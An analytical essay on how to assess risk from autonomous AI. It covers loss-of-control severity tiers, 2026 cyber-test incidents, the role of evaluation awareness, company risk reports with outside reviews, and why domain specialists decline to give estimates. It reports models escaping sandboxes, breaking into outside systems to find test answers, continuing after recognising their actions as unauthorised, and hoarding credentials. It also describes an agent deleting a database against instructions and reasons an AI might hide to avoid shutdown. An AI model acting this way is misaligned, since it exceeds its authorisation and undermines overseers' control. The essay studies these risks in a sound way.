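Stix and colleagues recommend that governments start with opportunity, because governments can restrict a system's access now, without waiting for researchers to agree about capability and propensity. The advice is sensible, but it has two difficulties, which they also discuss. Businesses and governments have growing incentives to give AI systems more access, so an assessment of today's settings will go out of date. And a sufficiently capable system may be able to gain access that nobody gave it, for example by manipulating the people who use it.

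### What the misuse method loses

Righetti could base part of his estimate for lone bioterrorists on 581 recorded attempts to obtain a weapon. There are no recorded catastrophes from AI acting on its own, which is one reason critics say the probabilities are guesses. This absence is weak evidence of safety, because highly capable agents have existed for only a short time, developers replace them every few months, and most of the concern is about systems more capable than any that have run so far.

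Assessors also lose what they know about human motives, because a model's tendencies come from training that developers only partly understand.

Even a good estimate of a model's propensity would imply a different pattern of risk from the same estimate for people. Science graduates decide independently, so a low rate of attempts per million people gives a fairly steady risk from year to year. Because a million copies of one model share the same training, they tend to act alike. If there is a one in a million chance that the model would attempt sabotage in some common situation, by far the most likely outcome is that no copy ever does, and the alternative is that a great many do at about the same time. The average number of attempts can be the same for people and the model, but the risk of an overwhelming number at once is much higher with the model.

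The third loss concerns testing, because a model's behavior, unlike a virus's growth, can depend on whether its surroundings look like a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its risk report that evaluation awareness may be more common in its models than it believes. If so, good behavior in a test would be weak evidence of good behavior elsewhere, especially for the most capable models, which are presumably the best at recognizing a test.

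### Degrees of loss of control

Severity is easier to discuss than probability because an assessor can ask how bad a scenario would be without knowing how likely it is. To assess the severity of loss of control, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four official or expert definitions, and kept the 12 that described the outcome concretely enough to estimate its cost.

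They wanted to rate each scenario on severity and persistence. Severity is how many people the event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it would be to stop both the AI system and whatever it has already set off, not counting repair of the damage already done. They used economic damage as a stand-in for both measures and divided the results into three levels.

| Degree | What it covers | Range of damage | Scenarios |
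|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, fairly easy to contain | Below about $1.4 billion | None |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult but possible to contain | From $1.4 billion up to an existential catastrophe | Eight: two engineered pandemics, two failures of critical infrastructure, a war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and a case of mass manipulation |
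| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent damage | About $550 trillion | Four, all of human extinction |

The lower boundary comes from a 2011 US government assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national event if it caused $1 billion in losses. Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation to $1.4 billion. Their scale is logarithmic and runs from 0 to 100. A scenario's position is 100 × log(damage in dollars) ÷ log(550 trillion). The lower boundary is therefore at 62, and the least damaging of the twelve scenarios, at about $30 billion, is at 71. The distance from 62 to 100 represents an almost 400,000-fold increase in damage, though it looks modest on the chart.

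One of the bounded scenarios illustrates the limits of the middle category. An AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, severely slowing hospitals and ports. People have no clear way to regain control at first, but they eventually take the systems offline and recover slowly. By contrast, Stix and colleagues classify two real events as deviation. In one, a coding agent deleted a company's database after being told not to change anything. In the other, an OpenAI agent bought something when the user had only asked it to find the cheapest option.

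The chart uses the same dollar figure for severity and persistence, so every scenario falls on a single diagonal line and persistence adds no information. The paper partly acknowledges this flaw. An AI system that did $50 billion of damage in an hour and then stopped would get the same persistence score as one that did it over five years while engineers tried to remove it. The number of extinction scenarios is also a poor guide to how much attention extinction deserves, because extinction is unusually easy to price and so passed the test of concreteness more easily than vaguer outcomes.

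Still, the three degrees help because the official definitions of loss of control may cover different cases. Read literally, the EU code's phrase about people losing the ability to reliably direct a model could cover the deleted database. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report required "no clear path to regaining control", which excludes it. Two assessors who agree about everything that is likely to happen could therefore give very different probabilities for "loss of control". Stix and colleagues think the EU code can't have been meant to include minor cases, since it treats loss of control as a risk with significant effects on the whole European market.

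Five of the eight bounded scenarios are pandemics, infrastructure failures or cybersecurity incidents, and established fields study all three. Stix and colleagues do not estimate how likely any of the scenarios is.

### The incidents of July and August 2026

In the summer of 2026, assessors got evidence from real networks when three AI companies and a government institute disclosed that models had affected outside organizations during tests of the models' hacking ability. Press accounts differ on the dates. OpenAI (2026) dated its first statement July 21 and published a longer account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on August 26, which may explain why ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) places the company's disclosure in August.

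| Who ran the tests | Disclosed | Outcome | Internet access during the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 21 | Models entered systems at Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's own research network | Blocked, but the models obtained it |
| Anthropic and an outside test provider | July 30, with a further case on September 9 | Models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems in four incidents | Open by mistake |
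| UK AI Security Institute | August 4 | An Anthropic model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations | Open on purpose |
| Meta | Early August | A model got around another company's security | Open, on purpose or by mistake |

The OpenAI case was the most serious. Its models escaped a closed test environment and, from about July 10, got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test. They obtained a limited amount of private data and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Most of the activity came from an experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had released. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on July 16. OpenAI did not connect the intrusion to its models until July 20, although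 one of its teams had noticed related behavior in late May. ABC News reported that about 700 agents were involved, based on an outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research.

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reported that models had entered the systems of three organizations in 6 of 141,006 test runs, the earliest in April. It had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, which turned out to be false. The two organizations it had reached by then had not noticed anything. In September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case, from January. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

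Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5, the model the UK institute was testing, went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs. The early August date for Meta's case comes from an Associated Press story that ABC News carried.

### What the incidents say about capability and propensity

The evidence on capability is strong because the target was a real company, so the test can't be called unrealistic. OpenAI's agents worked for days, shared discoveries and divided up the labor, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. The three cases that Anthropic described in July are less impressive technically because they involved only basic techniques, but those techniques were enough.

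The incidents do not show that a model could cause a catastrophe or prevent people from shutting it down. The companies stopped the tests, and OpenAI deactivated the experimental model. Nothing in their accounts suggests damage near $1.4 billion, so the incidents would probably count as deviations on Apollo's scale. The OpenAI case does not fit the label "fairly easy to contain" well, however, because the company took a long time to realize what was happening.

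The evidence on propensity is harder to interpret because people had told these models to break into something, a point Anthropic stresses. Anthropic found no sign that a model was pursuing a goal of its own, and regards its July incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. OpenAI describes its own case more harshly, saying that its models took "dangerous actions that no human directed" and calling the incident a "warning shot". Both descriptions can be right, because Anthropic had wrongly told its models that everything within reach was simulated, whereas OpenAI's models overcame a real restriction.

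The models' responses to signs that a target was real are more informative than the break-ins themselves. In Anthropic's July cases, Claude Opus 4.7 noted in its written reasoning that it had reached a real system and continued. Mythos 5 considered the possibility, then wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. A newer experimental model worked out that its target was real and stopped. At OpenAI, some agents wrote that their actions were probably unauthorized and continued, while others refused to take part. Some drifted from their assigned tasks and began collecting access and credentials for the group. Of everything in these incidents, this behavior comes closest to the classic worry that AI systems will seek power because it is useful for almost any goal, though here it grew out of an attempt to pass a test.

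Mythos 5 mistook the real world for a test and behaved badly. This complicates the usual concern about evaluation awareness, which is that a model will recognize a test and behave well only until it is over. An assessor therefore has to know how often a model misjudges its situation, as well as how it acts when it understands its situation correctly.

The rate of such incidents depends heavily on the setting, so an assessor can't measure it once and put it into a formula as the missing base rate. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, while the UK institute's nine in 43 is about one in five, although the two figures don't measure quite the same behavior. In a new test that OpenAI built after the incident, its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT service.

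All of this happened with some safeguards removed. Testers remove them deliberately to see the most a model can do, since filters that block hacking would hide it. This gives better evidence of capability but worse evidence of the risk to the public, because customers do not get the models in that state. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behavior. OpenAI says the monitoring system it had by late August would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

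These are the companies' own estimates of what would have happened, and they don't settle the matter. Anthropic's models still had their safety training, so the testers had mostly removed outside protections. More important, the companies ran their models this way on networks connected to the outside world. If autonomous harm is most likely inside AI companies, as Anthropic thinks, then the tests lacked safeguards in the same setting where that harm would probably occur.

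Security experts drew different lessons from the incidents. Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology told ABC News that vague instructions might lead a swarm of agents to attack hospitals next time. Sauvik Das, a Carnegie Mellon professor who works on AI and cybersecurity, thought existential risk was getting attention out of proportion to its likelihood. The incidents support Jackson's point that agents can attack targets nobody chose, but they provide very little evidence of how often such attacks would lead to an existential catastrophe.

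### Two outside judgments

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, published in February, judged that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control, but that they were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. It defined loss of control as a situation with no clear path to regaining control. It also found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which could let dangerous capabilities go unnoticed. The July incidents don't directly contradict the report's judgment about loss of control, because people regained control, but they make it look dated. OpenAI wrote in August that today's capabilities "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents", and its models had by then done several of the things such an incident would require.

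Anthropic's August risk report gives a more detailed argument about the company's own models. It concludes that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment is low because the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, serious hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and the company's safeguards would probably catch much of what remained. Anthropic considers the safeguards "likely" to prevent a catastrophe from harmful tendencies that it knows about or that appear only in some situations, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent one from a hidden tendency that runs through most of a model's behavior, where they would matter most. The company's previous report rated the overall risk "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

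METR reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also gave low risk as their best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did.

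Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments. A review done under those terms is more convincing when it criticizes the company than when it agrees.

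If Jurkovic and colleagues are right, the low rating won't last unless something else improves. Evidence that a model is too weak to do serious harm doesn't carry over to a more capable successor, though evidence that it is well behaved might if the successor is only somewhat more capable and has similar training. In June, METR could already find no upper limit to Mythos 5's abilities. Anthropic gave METR much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

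## Why some specialists stay within their own field

Few virologists or nuclear analysts have the knowledge to estimate whether a model has a hidden harmful tendency, and many leave the estimate to others. Hardly any have published their reasons. The arguments for staying within one's field come mainly from psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists. A specialist who says nothing about autonomous AI risk may accept all these arguments or may never have been asked about the risk.

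### Where assessments have stopped

On June 12, 2025, the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, brought more than 50 experts from universities, companies and government to Washington for a meeting on AI and biology. According to the Federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (January 2026), they discussed threats where the two fields meet, "particularly deliberate misuse", along with accidents. Participants worried that chatbots could help more people do dangerous work, and that specialized design tools could help skilled attackers do more harm than before. The policy options from the meeting, such as checking who orders synthetic DNA and limiting access to risky models, mostly guard against human attackers.

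Yong-Bee Lim, a member of the federation's staff, mentioned loss of control in a paper written for participants to read beforehand. Lim called biology and AI "value-neutral tools" whose outcomes depend on what people intend, but added that loss of control implies that AI systems "may operate with intent", which Lim thought "should be explored in the future".

This was one author's remark, so it does not show that 50 experts considered autonomous AI risk and set it aside. The narrow focus also does not seem to reflect contempt for the subject, because the co-host and funder was the Future of Life Institute. In 2023 this nonprofit organized a well-known open letter calling for a pause in AI development, partly out of fear that people would lose control of AI.

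The Federation of American Scientists returned to the question within a year. *Converging Risks*, the final report of the same project, was published in May 2026 under Lim's leadership and discusses AI as a possible "threat actor". It attributes the older boundaries to the roughly seventy years in which governments treated nuclear, biological and chemical dangers as separate problems, each with its own institutions and treaties. People who made careers in those institutions learned to ask which state or group might attack, and with what.

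Specialists' training may still affect how they see AI. In the Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026), Angela Kellett, who started out in nuclear nonproliferation, wrote that AI "doesn't simply introduce a new category of risk" but changes the speed, scale and interaction of existing ones. The word "simply" allows that AI may also introduce a new category, but a reader could easily miss this.

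In interviews, specialists often stay within their own field because the question is limited to it. In *Assessing the Dangers of AI and Biosecurity*, The Cipher Brief asked Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, how serious the threat was from his standpoint "as an expert in biosecurity". He answered that question, talking about epidemics that could follow from accidents or deliberate misuse.

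80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers*, a set of interviews by a careers-advice organization, has the same limit. The interviewers asked biosecurity experts how AI had changed their priorities in biosecurity. None of the published answers assesses AI that acts on its own, but the interviewers hadn't asked about it, so the omission is very weak evidence of the experts' views. The interviews also date from about 2023, when ChatGPT was new. One expert was reluctant to go into detail even about AI and biology, explaining, "I haven't worked on this personally".

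It is hard to find a named specialist in biosecurity, cybersecurity or nuclear policy who has publicly declined to judge autonomous AI risk because it is outside their competence. The clearest statement of this kind from 2026 is by a mathematician. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explained that he had joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute "not because I am an expert" but because he did not know how worried he ought to be. He still read up on the question and published a long post about the arguments, but did not try to persuade anyone of a particular position.

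### Judgment without feedback

The psychologists Gary Klein, who admired the quick decisions of firefighters, and Daniel Kahneman, who documented the errors of confident professionals, had long disagreed about expert intuition. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that an expert's intuition can be trusted when the environment contains regular patterns and the expert has had long practice in it with prompt, clear feedback. Firefighters usually meet both conditions, while stock pickers and long-range political forecasters do not. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the intuition is reliable, because people can feel just as sure when the conditions are missing.

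A virologist who predicts that a cell culture will fail finds out within days. Someone who gives a 5 percent chance that people lose control of AI by 2040 must wait until 2040, and even then will learn little. If people have not lost control by then, the result favors the 5 percent forecast over a 20 percent forecast by a factor of only about 1.2 (0.95 ÷ 0.80). It would take many resolved forecasts like this to tell a good forecaster from a bad one.

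Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) gives some idea of how well experts forecast without good feedback. Tetlock, also a psychologist, collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. On average, they did worse than simple statistical rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue. They were no more accurate in their own specialty than well-informed outsiders.

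This last finding is a problem for anyone who cites Tetlock's work to argue that virologists should leave the question to AI researchers. AI researchers have had no feedback on AI catastrophes either. They know far more about AI systems than virologists do, but Tetlock's experts also knew far more about their countries than the outsiders did.

A better response to missing feedback is to ask smaller questions. Tetlock's later research found that some people forecast well and that practice, scoring and teamwork help, though mostly on questions that resolve within about a year. An assessor can split a long-range question into parts, some of which resolve that quickly, such as whether a model will complete a given task by next summer or whether a monitoring system will detect a staged act of sabotage. The biosecurity specialists who predicted the result of Active Site's laboratory trial got this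 kind of feedback.

Even that feedback can come too late to be much use. One participant in the federation's roundtable pointed out that the research shaping policy in 2025 was published in 2024 and tested models from 2022.

Specialists who decline to estimate a model's propensity to do harm because they lack feedback also face a problem of consistency. Dozens of specialists have estimated the yearly probability of AI-assisted epidemics that kill 100,000 people, though nobody has had feedback on those either. Some stages of such an attack, such as growing a virus or avoiding the police, are familiar, but the number of people who would want to cause an epidemic is nearly as hard to know as a model's propensity to do harm. If specialists may estimate that number with suitable warnings, it is hard to see why a lack of feedback alone should stop them from estimating the propensity.

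### Epistemic trespassing

Missing feedback affects everyone who tries to answer the question, but a separate objection concerns people from other fields. In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne examined experts who judge questions in fields where they lack the relevant evidence or skills. A standard example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes in chemistry and peace, then spent years promoting large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for diseases including cancer.

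Experts who make judgments outside their field have trouble noticing their mistakes because they often lack the skills to spot them. An expert on nuclear deterrence, for example, might assume that an AI system, like a government, would avoid actions that invite retaliation. Research on deterrence does not show that AI systems behave this way, but the expert could mistake the assumption for expertise because it has served them well for decades when applied to governments.

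Mikkel Gerken, another philosopher, was more concerned with the audience. Listeners who know that someone is a distinguished scientist may trust them on subjects they have never studied. In *Expert Trespassing Testimony and the Ethics of Science Communication* (2018), he proposed as a guideline that experts speaking outside their field should say they aren't giving expert testimony whenever people could reasonably think they are. This is much less demanding than staying silent, and a biosecurity specialist could do it in one sentence.

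The harder problem is deciding which field a question belongs to. Ballantyne recognized that many questions are hybrids, which require evidence or skills from several fields. These questions would go unanswered if all specialists stayed within their own fields. Whether an AI system could cause a pandemic on its own is a hybrid question, and an AI researcher who says that it could is trespassing on biology. One of the biosecurity experts whom 80,000 Hours interviewed complained of a "long history" of technologists oversimplifying how easy it is to misuse biology. The same expert wanted discussions to include people who understand AI, biosecurity and security.

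In September 2026, 42 mathematicians who belong to Britain's national academy of sciences wrote to its president about existential risk from AI, a subject outside their field. Green (2026), who announced the letter in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, argued that mathematicians, perhaps more than other scientists, can see "independently, and very clearly" that the speed of AI development is a reason to be very worried.

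The mathematicians were partly within their own field when their letter addressed AI's capabilities. They can judge better than almost anyone how quickly AI has improved at mathematics, which is evidence about one demanding kind of reasoning. But their training does not equip them to judge whether a model that proves theorems would try to escape control, or whether a company's security would stop it. Their letter therefore deserves more weight as a warning about how fast AI is improving than as an estimate of existential risk.

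They are, however, more independent than AI company staff. The *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* states that none of them has "any significant involvement with AI companies". Terence Tao, who published Green's announcement on his blog, supported the letter but could not sign it because he had collaborated with the industry. With autonomous AI risk, the people who know the systems best often work for the companies that sell them. A rule that only they may speak would leave the public with few independent judges.

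### Numbers without base rates

In 2024 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued that governments should not base policy on anyone's estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity. A forecaster can justify a probability with a record of similar cases, a well-tested theory, or personal judgment. Insurers have records of past accidents, and astronomers can use theory to calculate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth. Forecasters of human extinction by AI have neither, so they can only use judgment, and nobody can check how accurate people's judgment is about events this rare.

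The published estimates support this complaint. Axios collected estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe that range from around 10 percent to 99.99 percent, the figure given by Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist, said only that it was much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. The estimates do not all refer to the same event. A regulator who chose one figure would be choosing which person to believe. Hinton, who has given a figure himself, told CNN that people who do so are "just giving you their gut feeling".

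A specialist who normally counts incidents and tests samples may see this as reason enough to give no number. But governments still have to decide what to do, and doing nothing also rests on an assumption about the risk. The Federation of American Scientists wrote in May 2026 that policymakers cannot avoid making assumptions about where AI is heading, but they can make them explicit enough to test and debate.

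A decision may also require less precision than the critics suppose. Take an invented safety measure that costs $1 billion and would remove a tenth of the risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe. It pays for itself, on average, if the chance of the catastrophe is above 0.1 percent. An official who cannot choose between 1 and 20 percent can still approve it. One who cannot rule out 0.001 percent has a real problem, and no argument about the need to decide will make it go away. (The tenth is a guess too.)

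Narayanan and Kapoor accept that governments have to act, and they recommend policies that would be worth having even if the risk turned out to be negligible. This is good advice for cheap measures, like better network security. It helps less with expensive ones, such as pausing the development of new models. Those make sense only if the risk is substantial, so somebody has to judge how large it is.

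Hinton called the estimates gut feelings but did not withdraw his own, which also shows that a person can distrust the numbers and still take the danger seriously.

### Near and manageable dangers

A specialist might think the risk from autonomous AI can be assessed well and still prefer to work on misuse, because misuse is happening now and there are known ways to reduce it. People could easily cite Sella Nevo, who directs a center on AI and security at the research organization RAND, in support of this view. In RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), an interview from July, he named cyberattacks as the most imminent risk, "even if it's not the worst-case scenario".

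The interviewer asked what concerned him most within a year, so he ranked the dangers by how soon they might arrive. He expected AI to help attackers before defenders could catch up. He also thought that models able to break into an entire business network might spread within the year to people with no hacking skill. He did not name the worst case or say how likely it was.

Nevo mentioned that a frontier model had hacked an outside company on its own that same week, and he inferred that criminals around the world might eventually have such capabilities. The inference is sensible, since a model that can break into a network alone can also do so on request, but it treats an autonomous incident as evidence about misuse. A reader who saw only the ranking would not learn that the incident also bears on the risk of AI acting on its own.

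Biosecurity specialists can also point to measures that governments could take now. Participants in the federation's roundtable disagreed about how much AI helps attackers, but many were confident that DNA screening, model safeguards, monitoring and preparation for outbreaks would reduce the risk. A specialist may well achieve more by spending a year on DNA screening than by spending it debating superintelligence.

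Whether society as a whole should give the nearer danger priority depends on the size of both risks and on how much a given effort would reduce each. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI-assisted crime has a 50 percent chance of causing $20 billion in damage next year, while loss of control has a 0.1 percent chance of causing $100 trillion. The average loss is $10 billion for crime and $100 billion for loss of control. A program that prevents a fifth of the loss from crime saves $2 billion on average. Spending the same money on loss of control saves $1 billion if it removes one percent of that risk, and $5 billion if it removes five percent. The nearer danger can therefore deserve priority even when its average loss is smaller. But showing that it does requires an estimate of the other risk, which the specialist wanted to avoid giving.

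The same uncertainty affects arguments for prioritizing extinction risk. Gowers notes that lowering the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent would save more than eight million lives on average. His arithmetic is correct if he means a tenth of a percentage point, but nobody knows whether a group of mathematicians, or anyone else, could lower the risk by that much.

Autonomous AI risk may not be more distant, either. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that without more work on safeguards, AI agents acting together could seize control of the internet within six to twelve months, the Associated Press reported. If he was right, this danger was about as close as the one Nevo described. Some defenses also work against both, such as better network security, which helps protect a company from criminals using AI and from AI agents acting on their own.

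### Professional duty and credibility

Specialists also have to protect their standing with the people they advise. Someone who has spent years persuading ministers to fund disease surveillance may hesitate to sign a statement about human extinction, because a minister who finds the statement absurd may also stop taking their advice on surveillance. The biosecurity expert who complained about technologists had heard for 20 years that each new technology would let anyone become a bioterrorist, and false alarms like these make later warnings harder to believe.

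The reaction to Jacob Coxon shows that the worry is realistic. In September 2026 Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) describes how scientists at Anthropic and OpenAI supported him while a Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". Because Anthropic was preparing to go public, some people suspected that talk of dangerous power served as advertising. Coxon replied that he had left two months before his shares would have vested. A virologist with no connection to the company might reasonably prefer to avoid such arguments.

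Courts apply a more principled version of this caution. In English law, ordinary witnesses may generally report only what they saw or heard. Experts may also give opinions, because judges and juries lack the knowledge to form their own, but only within their expertise. Civil court rules require experts to make clear when a question falls outside it.

Some specialists stay within their own field because they can make mistakes outside it, as the trial of Sally Clark shows. A jury convicted her in 1999 of murdering her two baby sons, after the pediatrician Roy Meadow testified that the chance of two natural cot deaths in a family like hers was about 1 in 73 million. He had squared the chance of one such death, 1 in 8,543, which is correct only if the two deaths are independent. The deaths of two brothers probably aren't independent, because brothers share genes and a home. This was a question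 of statistics, which was outside Meadow's field. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 2003, mainly because a pathologist had withheld test results, though it also criticized Meadow's figure.

The comparison with expert witnesses supports restraint, but not the way specialists usually practice it. An expert witness has to say openly when a question is outside their expertise, and a biosecurity panel that reports a probability for terrorist attacks without ever mentioning AI acting alone has not done so.

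A court also has someone responsible for the whole case. If the pediatrician will not discuss statistics, the lawyers can call a statistician, and the judge can see that a question remains open. Nobody reliably does this for AI risk, so when a specialist declines to address a question outside their field, it may go unnoticed and unanswered.

### Abstaining, denying and ranking

Public debate tends to sort people into those who worry about AI catastrophe and those who don't. The second group includes people with at least three different positions: "I cannot judge this", "this is unlikely" and "this deserves less attention". The first is about the speaker's ability to judge the risk, the second is about how likely catastrophe is, and the third is about what people should do.

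The argument that followed Coxon's resignation contained all three. On the worried side, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's center for AI standards, as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

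Gowers said that he did not know. Peter Slattery, an MIT researcher who studies the future of computing, was also unsure but leaned toward concern. Neither called a catastrophe unlikely. Slattery told ABC News that he gave the scenario credence but saw "a lot of uncertainty" about whether AI could keep improving itself in the way the scenario requires.

LeCun did, at least in comparison with nuclear war. Sauvik Das, the Carnegie Mellon professor who thought that existential risk got more attention than its likelihood justified, held both the second and third positions. His complaint about attention depends on his judgment of the likelihood, so evidence of a higher risk would weaken both.

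In the essay *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, the journalist Franzen (2026) is less worried about AI killing humanity than about people using AI "to oppress, hurt and kill" one another. A reader could accept this ranking and still think the risk of AI killing humanity justifies a great deal of work.

In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Benthall (2026) defines risk as hazard multiplied by exposure and vulnerability, then objects that nobody has said precisely what the hazard is, since "AI" can mean almost anything. If he is right, nobody can calculate the risk, which is a reason to abstain from estimating it. Yet he also estimates that more mundane harms are far likelier. That may well be true, but it needs separate evidence, because a vaguely defined hazard isn't necessarily small.

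The five reasons for staying within one's field give these positions very different amounts of support.

| Reason | "I cannot judge this" | "This is unlikely" | "This deserves less attention" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range estimates get no feedback | Supports it | No support, since low estimates are as untested as high ones | No support |
| The question lies outside the specialist's field | Supports it for that specialist | No support, since denial would also be trespassing | A reason for that specialist to work on something else, but not for everyone |
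| There are no base rates | Supports giving no number | Very little, because capable agents are so new | Some, if policy should rest only on measurable risks |
| Misuse is nearer and easier to reduce | No support | No support | Supports it, given some estimate of the other risk |
| Specialists have a duty to protect their credibility | Supports it, if they say so openly | No support | No support |

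A specialist who has one of these reasons for abstaining should be as unwilling to endorse a probability of one in a million as one in ten. In conversation, people often reject one in ten as a wild guess but then treat the risk as zero, which is also a guess.

Some arguments for "unlikely" are better. The International AI Safety Report judged early in 2026 that AI systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, and METR later gave limited capability as its main reason for rating the risk from Anthropic's models as low. Past hype about new technologies is also some reason to doubt dramatic forecasts. But the first two arguments depend on detailed knowledge of current AI systems and will need revision as those systems improve. The third requires judging whether AI resembles the technologies that disappointed people.

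Specialists can sometimes argue that an outcome is unlikely using only knowledge from their own field. A virologist who argues that no pathogen could kill everyone on Earth, whoever released it, is making a judgment about biology. That argument makes one route to extinction less likely, even if the attacker is an AI system, and the virologist doesn't have to assess the other routes to make it.

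## Why others want specialists to go further

A virologist who argues that no pathogen could kill everyone on Earth has assessed only a small part of the risk from AI acting on its own. There are four main arguments for asking specialists to assess more of that risk. Each has a serious reply, and the last raises the awkward question of who counts as an expert on autonomous AI risk.

### The means an AI system would need

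To do great harm, an AI system would have to act through something, such as a virus, a power grid, a weapon or people who do what it asks. Established fields study all of these. In *Catastrophic AI misuse*, 80,000 Hours argues that even the most damaging cyberattack would fall far short of causing human extinction, and that any existential risk from cyberattacks would probably involve another danger, such as nuclear weapons. To judge such a scenario, specialists have to work out whether an intruder could get into the network and whether that access would be enough to launch a missile. Much of their answer would be the same whether the intruder was a person or an AI system.

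A specialist can give a conditional estimate, which is a probability that assumes a stated condition. For example, someone could ask a biosecurity panel, "Suppose an AI system is trying to have a dangerous virus made. It has $1 million and an internet connection but no body. How likely is it to succeed within a year?" The panel could answer without having any view on whether an AI system would ever try.

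Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who object to numerical estimates of extinction risk, also give specialists a large role. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that the main defenses against misaligned AI are outside the model, in the same places as the defenses against misuse. To defend against AI-written phishing emails, they would rely more on spam filters, safer browsers and staff training than on a model that refuses to write persuasive emails. If they are right, specialists in those defenses already know much of what is needed to assess the risk from AI acting on its own.

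The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster progress, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that ordinary cybersecurity depends on assumptions that a superhuman AI system would break. It assumes that defenders know which programs they can trust, that attackers spend less on any one target than a state could, and that attackers may evade the law but cannot overturn it. The group borrows a joke from James Mickens, who divided all attackers into Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, which no defense can stop, and everyone else, against whom a good password is enough.

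This reply weakens a security specialist's estimate more than a virologist's. Breaking into a network means beating the people who defend it, so a cleverer attacker is more likely to succeed. Being clever helps much less with making cells grow faster, though it might help an attacker choose a worse virus. Both specialists also know mainly the methods that people have already thought of. 80,000 Hours points out that physicists first theorized nuclear weapons only twelve years before the bombing of Hiroshima. An estimate that covers only known methods is therefore a lower bound on the risk of catastrophe.

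### Which human limits would bind an AI system

Estimates of misuse risk are low partly because human attackers are few, afraid of capture, unskilled and easily discouraged. If these limits don't apply to an AI system, a low estimate of the risk from terrorists is a poor guide to what the system could do.

| Limit on human attackers | Would it bind an AI system acting alone? | Nearest equivalent for the AI system |
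|---|---|---|
| Fear of prison or death | No | Shutdown or retraining, if its behavior tends to avoid them |
| Few people want to kill at random | Not in the same form | The tendencies that its training produced |
| Lack of knowledge | Less and less | Mistakes that it fails to notice |
| Lack of practical skill in a laboratory | Yes, because it has no hands | Dependence on hired workers, outside laboratories or robots |
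| Giving up | Mostly not | Drifting off a long task, or replacement by a newer model |
| Lack of money and materials | Yes | The same, though it might earn or steal money online |
| Accomplices who talk | Partly | Human helpers, or other AI agents, that expose it |
| Danger of catching the disease | No | Dependence on the people who keep its computers running |

The threat of prison does not deter an AI system, because it cannot be imprisoned. But it might still try to avoid discovery, since it will do worse at almost any goal if people shut it down. That risk could deter a weak system that is likely to fail, but give a more capable one a reason to hide.

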